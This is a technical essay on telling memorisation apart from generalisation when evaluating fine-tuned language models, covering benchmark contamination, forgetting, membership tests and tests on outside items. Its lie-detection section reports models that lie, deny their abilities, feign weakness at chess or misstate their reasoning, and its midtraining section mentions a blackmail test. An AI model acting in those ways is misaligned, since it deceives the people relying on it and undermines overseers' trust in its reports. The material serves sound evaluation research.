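Lu and colleagues checked whether exposure during pre-training would interfere with ICP-MIA, their membership test based on how much a helpful prompt raises a text's probability. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on medical questions, then replaced a growing share of the 500 non-members with Wikipedia passages from Pythia's pre-training data. If the earlier exposure made those passages look like members, the test should have become much worse at separating members from non-members. It became only slightly worse, and they conclude that memorisation from pre-training is too weak to undermine the test.

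That conclusion may not hold for benchmark questions. The members were medical exchanges and the replacements were encyclopedia passages, so the test could have separated them because they are different kinds of text. Pythia also trained on most of its data about once, while copies of a popular benchmark can appear many times in web data.

### Base models that recite test sets

Evidence from November 2026 suggests that some recent models have been heavily exposed to benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model several solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions and answers from the same test set that were not in the prompt. An item counted as leaked only if the complete question, its options or context, and its reference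 answer all matched. One model reproduced a misspelling from the original HumanEval test set.

The table gives the share of each test set that the models wrote out. OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions, and GPQA contains graduate-level ones.

| Base model | HumanEval | GSM8K | OpenBookQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
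| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 34.6% |

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average score of the four models across all 20 benchmarks, at 85.2. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four. That correction is harsh, because the model could probably have solved some leaked questions without training on them.

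Suppose a developer fine-tunes this model on in-house maths problems and uses GSM8K as the non-members. The base model already gets 91% of GSM8K right and can write out most of the test set, so the fine-tuned model would have to score above 91% on the in-house problems before any positive gap appeared. Splitting GSM8K at random into members and non-members would make the two sets comparable, but the gap could hardly exceed 9 points because the model would start at about 91% on both.

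The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than the high figures, because a model may have trained on items that it didn't write out word for word in this test.

### What later training erases

A model's advantage on items it has trained on gradually shrinks as it trains on new data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data of a model with 124 million parameters, repeating some up to 144 times, and held out 10,000 others. Right after training on the inserted questions, the model did much better on them than on the held-out ones. After about 12.5 billion more tokens of clean text, this advantage was gone, even for questions repeated 144 times.

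The same trend appeared in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Inserting four copies of each question from four benchmarks raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. Completing 13% of the remaining training then removed 87% of that gain, leaving about 2 points.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reproduced this forgetting, but found that questions with 144 copies kept a statistically significant advantage. The researchers suspect the groups of questions differed in some other way, in which case memorisation didn't cause this gap either.

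Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, each step multiplies the weights by (1 − γλ) before adding the new update. After T steps at a constant learning rate, the original contribution of an earlier update has shrunk to

(1 − γλ)^T

of its initial size. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that actual forgetting was faster than this. From the published training settings, they estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%, though they describe the method as a heuristic.

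At the end of training, the model's advantage was smallest on leaked questions it had processed early and largest on those spread evenly through training. When Bordt and colleagues repeatedly trained the model on the same 100 million tokens after the leak, instead of on new text, the forgetting stopped before the advantage reached zero. Fine-tuning repeats the members of the training set in every epoch, so memorisation of them is likely to persist until the developer trains the model on other data.

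Even within one fine-tuning run, the order of items affects how easily they can be identified as members. Lu and colleagues divided a training set into ten parts and trained on them in a fixed order. With a constant learning rate, items in the last parts were the easiest to identify. When the learning rate fell towards zero at the end of the run, items from earlier parts were the easiest, because the last updates were too small to have much effect. A small average gap between members and non-members can therefore hide a larger gap for items from one stage of the run.

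In these studies, "forgetting" means that the advantage no longer appears when researchers test the model without further fine-tuning. Kocyigit and Yildirim's base models had also forgotten the leaked questions in this sense, but clean fine-tuning restored part of the advantage.

### Reinforcement learning after contaminated fine-tuning

Later reinforcement learning can remove most of the confidence gap between members and non-members while leaving the inflated score in place. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly split six maths and science benchmarks in half and added one half to the supervised fine-tuning data of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The model's average score was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after clean fine-tuning. A membership test based on loss separated the two halves with an AUC of 0.75.

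A short stage of reinforcement learning on clean problems reduced that AUC to 0.61, and every other detection method tested also did worse. But the model's average score was still 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model that went through both stages without any benchmark questions. Further supervised fine-tuning on clean data didn't conceal the contamination. Reinforcement learning made the model more confident in its answers generally, so its confidence on non-members moved closer to its confidence on members.

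A small confidence gap in a finished reasoning model is therefore poor evidence that its earlier supervised fine-tuning was uncontaminated. An evaluator should ask the developer for the version saved just before reinforcement learning and measure the gap there. If only the final model is available, accuracy is again the better measure, because the higher scores from contamination remain after reinforcement learning.

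### What an evaluator can check

#### When the earlier training data are public

If the base model's training data are public, the evaluator can search them for every member and non-member. Shi and colleagues did this for OLMo 2 with infini-gram, an index for finding word sequences of any length in very large text collections. The search has to cover every collection the developer used. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched OLMo 2's full training data for passages from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Of the 219 problems long enough to test, 35% had a 25-word passage from their middle in the data. Only 7% did in a large collection of general web text, so most of the exposure came from specialised maths data.

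The evaluator can then divide the items into four groups by whether each was in the fine-tuning data and whether it was in the earlier data. Comparing members with non-members among the items with no match in the earlier data shows the effect of fine-tuning on new material. Repeating the comparison among the matched items shows how much earlier exposure changes that effect. Because a search for exact phrases misses rewordings, some exposed items will end up in the unmatched groups.

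#### When the earlier training data are not public

The safest non-members are questions written after the base model's release, though even these may not be entirely new. Versions of several problems from the 2025 AIME were online before the competition.

For older items, evaluators often give the model the first part of a question and check whether it reproduces the rest. Anand tested the reliability of this method on seven models. One Qwen model's completions were close enough to the original to count as contaminated on 31.5% of problems when at most 8 words were left, compared with 5.5% when at least 25 words were left. Short endings are often easy to guess. With 80% of each question in the prompt, the models exactly reproduced the rest for 6.2% of problems from the 2026 AIME, which took place after all seven models were released. With 60% or less, they never reproduced the rest exactly.

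Anand recommends prompts with at most 60% of the question, endings of at least 15 words, exact matching, and controls in the same style from after the training cutoff. Giving the same questions to models from other families also helps, because if they complete a question too, its ending is probably predictable.

A clean result on a fine-tuned model is weak evidence that the model was never exposed to the test data. Earlier research found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could exactly complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each. A model that DeepSeek fine-tuned from it could do so for only 2.6%, although it may well have kept some of the benefit of that exposure. The evaluator should therefore run the test on the base model too.

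Another option is to reword the non-members or change their numbers, then test the fine-tuned model on these variants. In Schaeffer and colleagues' models, the whole benefit of contamination disappeared when they made either change to the MATH problems. If the variants are no harder than the originals, a much lower score on them suggests that the non-member score depended on earlier exposure.

An evaluator who can run the fine-tuning recipe can check for dormant exposure more directly by fine-tuning another copy of the base model on similar questions from neither subset, then testing it on both. This copy has had the kind of training that brought back leaked answers in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, but it hasn't trained on the members. Any gap between its scores on the two subsets must come from difficulty, earlier exposure or chance, and the evaluator can subtract this gap instead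 of the base model's.

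## Learning the training distribution without memorising items

If an evaluator splits the items at random, corrects for earlier exposure and finds no gap between members and non-members in a large enough test, then training on particular items had little effect on the scores. But the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model has the ability that the questions are meant to test.

### Why a zero gap can't show general skill

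If the people who wrote the hospital's questions worded the right answers more carefully than the wrong ones, the longest option might be right in 70% of them. A model that learned only to pick the longest option would then get about 70% of both members and non-members right, since the same people wrote both. The gap would be about zero, although the model had learned no medicine. On an exam where the longest option is right only a quarter of the time, it would score about 25%.

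A random split gives both subsets the same mix of topics, templates and writers' habits. Whatever the model learns about that mix raises its average score on both subsets equally, so this increase cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other.

A more careful comparison would still give a gap of zero. Ten times as many questions would only make that estimate more precise, and a swapped-halves design wouldn't change it, because the longest option is usually right in both halves.

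To see what is missing, think of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on a group of items as a sum of up to four parts:

- b, the base model's accuracy on those items
- g, the general improvement, which would appear on any items that test the same ability
- d, the improvement that appears only on items from the training distribution
- m, the improvement from having trained on the item itself

With a random split, this gives

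members = b + g + d + m

non-members = b + g + d

The accuracy gap between members and non-members is m, the gain from memorising items. The improvement on non-members is g + d, where g is the gain in the tested ability and d is the gain from learning the training distribution. The evaluator can't separate g from d using these two subsets, so they also need outside items, which test the same ability but come from a different distribution. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on these items is b′ + g, where b′ is the base model's accuracy on them.

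Suppose the hospital obtains 1,000 questions on the same topics from another exam board. The first two rows below repeat the invented scores from the original example.

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 55% | 92% | 37 points |
| Non-members | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| Outside items | 52% | 56% | 4 points |

Fine-tuning added 15 points on non-members, but only 4 of them carry over to the other board's questions. Anyone judging the model by non-members would therefore expect nearly four times the benefit it brings on questions from elsewhere. Comparing improvements accounts for the other board's questions being a little harder only if general learning would raise both groups by the same number of points, which is the parallel trends assumption again.

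### Learning about events the model never read about

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models learn facts one at a time or learn the general character of a dataset. GPT-4o invented 100 events, so that no model could already know the facts, and wrote 15 documents about each in the style of news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. It also wrote questions about each document. The researchers kept the 3,036 distinct questions that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the document, and gave each one four answer options.

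They then trained several open models on the documents covering two thirds of the events, mixed with ordinary web text so that 5% of each batch was fiction. The models never trained on the questions. A model that stored separate facts should improve only on questions about the events in its training documents.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
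| Questions about events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Questions about held-out events | 30.5% | 43.4% |

Accuracy rose by 13.4 points on the trained events and by 12.9 points on events the model had never read about, a base-adjusted gap of only about half a point. The final gap of 1.9 points is about one standard error, even before accounting for the questions being grouped about 30 to an event.

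The improvement must have come from the fictional documents, because a control model trained only on the web text did not improve. Kirchenbauer and colleagues traced part of the improvement on unfamiliar events to the answer options. The program that generated the wrong options had used the phrase "Western and Eastern" in almost a third of the questions, and the base model often ranked it first. Among the questions that the model newly got right, it had previously chosen this phrase in 26% of those about trained events and 30% of those about held-out events. Shared words and names didn't explain which held-out questions improved.

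The researchers conclude that the models mainly learned the distribution rather than individual items, but they don't regard this as proven. Some questions had two nearly identical options, such as "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity", so even a model that had learned the fact could get them wrong. Better questions might reveal a larger item-level effect. The invented events may also overlap more than the researchers intended, since one model generated them all.

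The choice of test also matters. After longer training, the same kind of model could write out the last 50 tokens of its training documents exactly, but almost never did so for held-out documents. Training only on short fact sheets about the events produced the fastest memorisation and the smallest improvement on the questions, although the models saw each sheet far more often because there were so few.

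Other training methods can produce the opposite pattern. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a method with a setting that strengthens memorisation. Raising it improved accuracy on questions the models had trained on but barely changed accuracy on unseen questions. This would show up as a gap between members and non-members, because almost all of the improvement is on the specific questions in the training set.

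### False rules in arithmetic

It is unclear what regularity the models learned in the event experiment. Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by choosing the regularity themselves. Their *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* explains the method and leaves findings to later studies that use it.

The toolkit covers the 81 additions from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. It randomly selects 57 for fine-tuning and holds out 24. The answers in the training data follow a false rule, such as the true sum plus 18, so that 5 + 3 = 26. For a control model, each addition has its own random offset between 1 and 18, so the answers follow no rule. The control can learn its 57 answers only by memorising them and can match the 24 held-out answers only by chance.

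The toolkit scores every whole number from 2 to 36 as a possible answer to every addition and reports three measures:

- Hits are additions where the target answer is the most probable of these candidates.
- Probability is the target's share of the total probability the model gives to the candidates.
- Surprise is the loss on the target answer.

Like other measures based on loss, surprise can fall sharply while hits and average probability barely change. Each scored answer includes an end marker, so the probability of "2" doesn't include cases where the model would go on to write "20".

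The model has memorised its answers if it has many hits on the 57 seen additions but no more than the control on the 24 held-out ones, and it has learned the rule if it has many hits on both. A model that could already add might follow the constant rule just by adding 18 to its usual answer, so the toolkit also has a rule that depends on the order of the numbers. The answer is the sum plus 18 if the first number is at least as large as the second, and the sum plus 9 otherwise, so 5 + 3 = 26 and 3 + 5 = 17.

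With only 24 held-out additions, the model trained on the rule must clearly outperform its control to show a significant difference. If the control gets 2 hits, the model needs at least 8 in the toolkit's one-sided test (p = 0.036). With 7 hits, p would be 0.068.

A model can learn a false rule and have no accuracy gap between members and non-members. For example, a model that had learned to add 18 to every sum would score 100% on both when graded against the training answers. If it applied that rule to all arithmetic, it would get every real addition wrong.

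The held-out additions also can't show how widely the model applies the rule. The toolkit writes every question in the form "5 + 3 =", so the model might still answer 8 when the same question is written in words. Testing this would require items from outside the toolkit, such as word problems or sums of larger numbers.

The toolkit also includes the reverse experiment, which fine-tunes a model on a fixed wrong answer for each of the 81 additions, then retrains it on the correct sums for the 57 seen ones. The model has relearned arithmetic in general if the 24 held-out sums recover as well, and only the retrained answers if they do not.

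### Facts that a model can recall but not use

A model can also memorise its training items perfectly but be unable to use them. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 biomedical or academic facts at a time. Before fine-tuning, the models answered 4% to 6% of a sample of the training questions correctly.

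The researchers then asked two kinds of question that the models had not trained on. A chaining question combines two facts. For example, the models trained on the facts that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3, and the researchers asked which drug targets the proteins that embryos express. An intersection question is about what two things share, such as which protein carries two given drugs.

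| | Lowest of the six models | Highest of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the trained facts | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| Intersection questions | 77.4% | 98.2% |
| Chaining questions | 4.6% | 18.2% |

Dai and colleagues call the difference between recall and reasoning the Knowing–Using Gap. It is not a gap between members and non-members, because the chaining questions, besides being absent from training, use new templates and need two steps instead of one. A model might fail them because it is bad at answering two-step questions immediately, whatever facts they involve.

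There is some evidence for this objection. When the researchers asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in two steps before answering, its chaining accuracy rose from 12.4% to 39.0%. The good results on intersection questions don't answer the objection. Those questions also use new templates, but the correct answer is often one the model memorised for one of the two facts, so the model may need only recall.

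However, the facts do seem to be present in a form the model could use. The researchers copied the model's internal representation of the first thing named in a question, such as "embryo", from one layer to another while the model answered. This adds no new information, but it raised chaining accuracy for the same Qwen model from 12.4% to 50.4%. Copying the representation from an unrelated question raised accuracy to only 19.4%. The 50.4% is an upper limit, because a question counted as solved if any pair of layers gave the right answer.

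A fairer test would change one thing at a time. The researchers could fine-tune the model on two-step questions about some of the facts, then ask it two-step questions about other facts it had memorised. They could also ask the base model two-step questions about facts it already knew. If the base model failed those too, the difficulty would be with two-step questions in general, not with facts learned through fine-tuning.

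For arbitrary facts like these, a large gap between members and non-members is no cause for concern. The training is meant to make the model memorise them, since nobody could infer which drug targets a protein from a list of other drugs. The evaluator should instead test whether the model can use what it memorised, which neither subset of single-fact questions tests.

### Adding items from outside the distribution

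An evaluator can get outside items from a new source, as in the example of the other exam board, or make them by changing existing items. Rewording a question tests whether the model depends on the phrasing, and changing the format, for example from multiple choice to short answer, tests whether it depends on the layout. It's best to make one change at a time, because a drop in performance after several changes could come from any of them.

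*Is One Score Enough?* (2026) applies a similar three-way test to methods that let a model store notes from earlier tasks. Many of these methods improved accuracy on the tasks the model worked through, but on held-out tasks of the same type they often did no better than a model without notes. On other types of tasks the benefit was weaker still, and the notes sometimes made the model worse. Evaluators face the same problem with these methods as with fine-tuning.

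#### Judging research ideas

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, fine-tuned models to read a short description of a research idea and predict which of four prestige levels its journal belonged to. The descriptions left out the methods, results, authors and journal. On 120 ideas from management research, four fine-tuned models scored between 55.0% and 59.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Memorised items can't explain these scores, because the test articles all appeared after June 2025 and were non-members of the fine-tuning set.

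The researchers then shortened the same test descriptions, removing much of the theoretical framing and the language about the study's contribution.

| Fine-tuned model | Full descriptions | Shortened descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 57.5% | 33.3% |

On the ordinary test, the smaller model looked slightly better than GPT-4.1. On the shortened descriptions, its accuracy fell to just above that of its base model, while GPT-4.1 kept most of its advantage. Most likely, the small model had learned to rely on how authors write about ideas aimed at prestigious journals, while the larger one had learned more about the ideas themselves.

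Shortening a description also removes information, so some of the drop could be unrelated to what the model learned. But GPT-4.1 scored 49.2% on the short versions, so they still contain enough information to do much better than random guessing. With 120 items, the 16-point difference between the models on the short versions is about 2.5 standard errors. GPT-4.1's drop of 6 points could easily be sampling noise.

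Gong and colleagues also changed the task and the age of the training data. GPT-4.1 had trained only on single descriptions, but it picked the better of two with 84.3% accuracy, compared with 76.0% before fine-tuning. This is good evidence that it had learned more than the training format. A Qwen model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the 2025 test, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. The older data led the model to predict the top level too often. The older set also had about a quarter fewer examples, which may explain some of the difference.

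#### Detecting lies

A bigger change in the test items can remove nearly all of the benefit of fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts in which open models contradicted something they had stated in a neutral setting. The types of lie included denying an ability, agreeing with a user's mistake and giving a false account of how the model reached an answer. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the types to say whether a transcript contained a lie, and tested them on the other half.

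The reported AUC for telling lies from truthful answers rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data. On other types it was between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model that had not been fine-tuned. Training for more epochs or combining more datasets did not close the gap.

The detectors transferred only between lies that looked alike. A detector trained on models denying an ability in an ASCII task also caught models that chose bad chess moves while claiming to be weak players, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on lies told in a role. This suggests that the detectors had learned the surface features of each type of lie.

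The lower score may be partly due to the test items. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 check the labels, about a quarter changed. Detectors also missed some kinds of false explanation even after training on them, and such lies would lower the score in the held-out half even if the detector had learned a general concept of lying. Still, someone who had tested only on new transcripts of familiar types would have expected the detector to be much more useful.

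#### Shaping a model's behaviour

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes tests at several distances from the training data. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 fictional documents about AI systems that behave well, and a second copy on the same number about AI systems that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in maths, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

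| Test | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions that the documents were based on | Clear difference, in the expected order |
| Multiple-choice questions from an AI safety textbook | Smaller difference |
| Seven tests of behaviour in conversation | No consistent difference between good and bad documents |
| Tests in which the model carries out tasks | No significant difference on average |

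The models trained on good and bad documents differed on two of the conversation tests. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better on a test of concern for people's long-term interests, and the model trained on good documents did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone. Both usually did at least as well as the copy trained without the documents. OpenAI suggests that training on the topic at all may matter more than what the documents describe.

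The tests differed in the behaviours they measured as well as in their distance from the training data. The later reasoning training may also have overwritten some of the effect, but all the tested models had been through it, so it doesn't by itself explain why the effect lasted on some tests and not others. The results are preliminary and come from one type of document and one size of model.

### Slightly altered items

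Evaluators can also make small changes to an item, called perturbations, and check whether the model still answers correctly. A model that memorised the original may repeat its old answer when the right answer has changed.

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) is an early example that uses puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Oliver says that he is a knight and that Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight. The only consistent answer is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave.

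The paper compares such puzzles with versions that change either one small part of a statement or a whole statement. If Oliver instead claims that he and Jacob are both knights, then both are. The two puzzles differ by one word and are about equally hard, so a model that gets only the original right has probably memorised it. But if Jacob's whole statement becomes "Oliver is a knight", both are knaves, and the puzzle is probably easier because Jacob's claim is simpler. A model could do better on this version even if it had memorised the original, which would hide the memorisation. A change that made the puzzle harder could falsely suggest memorisation.

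In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight code models on 19 benchmarks without knowing which items the models had trained on. They perturbed each prompt at increasing levels, keeping every change small enough that a person would ignore it. The sensitivity score is the largest drop in performance between one level and the next. If a model scores 90%, 88%, 45% and 43% at successive levels, its sensitivity is 0.43.

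Sensitivity varied greatly between models and tasks. It reached 0.8 for StarCoder on APPS, a set of programming problems, but stayed below 0.4 for QwenCoder on most benchmarks. Sensitivity was below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws that many researchers suspect has leaked into training data. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that the models generalise on CVEFixes.

Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that high sensitivity can mean either that the model memorised the item or that it never learned enough to solve the altered version. Low sensitivity is ambiguous too, because a model that scores 12%, 12%, 11% and 10% has a sensitivity of 0.01 even though it has learned little. Low sensitivity is therefore evidence of generalisation only if the model does well on the original items.

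Someone who knows the training data can do better by comparing the drops in accuracy on members and non-members, as with shuffled answer options. Suppose rewording lowers the hospital model's accuracy from 92% to 80% on members and from 70% to 66% on non-members. The 4 points lost on non-members come from harder questions or a dependence on the bank's usual style, since the model can't have memorised the wording of questions it wasn't trained on. The extra 8 points lost on members probably come from memorised wording. Running the base model on the reworded non-members would help separate difficulty from dependence on style.

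### Reading the three results together

The table below lists patterns an evaluator might find in the fine-tuned model's improvement over the base model on each group of items. It assumes that items were split randomly into members and non-members, and that each group has enough items to measure the improvement.

| Members | Non-members | Outside items | Most likely reading | Other explanations to check |
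|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | None | None | The model memorised items and learned little else | The items are arbitrary facts that nobody could infer, and the outside items ask about different ones |
| Large | Moderate | None | The model memorised items and learned regularities that hold only in this dataset | The outside items need extra steps or a format that the training didn't cover |
| Large | Moderate | Moderate | The model gained a skill that carries over, and also memorised items | The outside items share a cue with the training data |
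| Moderate | Moderate | None | The model learned regularities of the dataset, with little memorisation of items | The outside items are too hard or too easy to show an improvement |
| Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | The model gained a skill that carries over, with little memorisation | The outside items share a cue, or copies of them leaked into earlier training |
| Moderate | Moderate | Negative | The model learned something that is wrong elsewhere, like adding 18 to every sum | Fine-tuning changed the format of the answers, and the grading program marks them wrong |
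| None | None | None | The model learned little that the test measures | The base model was already near 100% |
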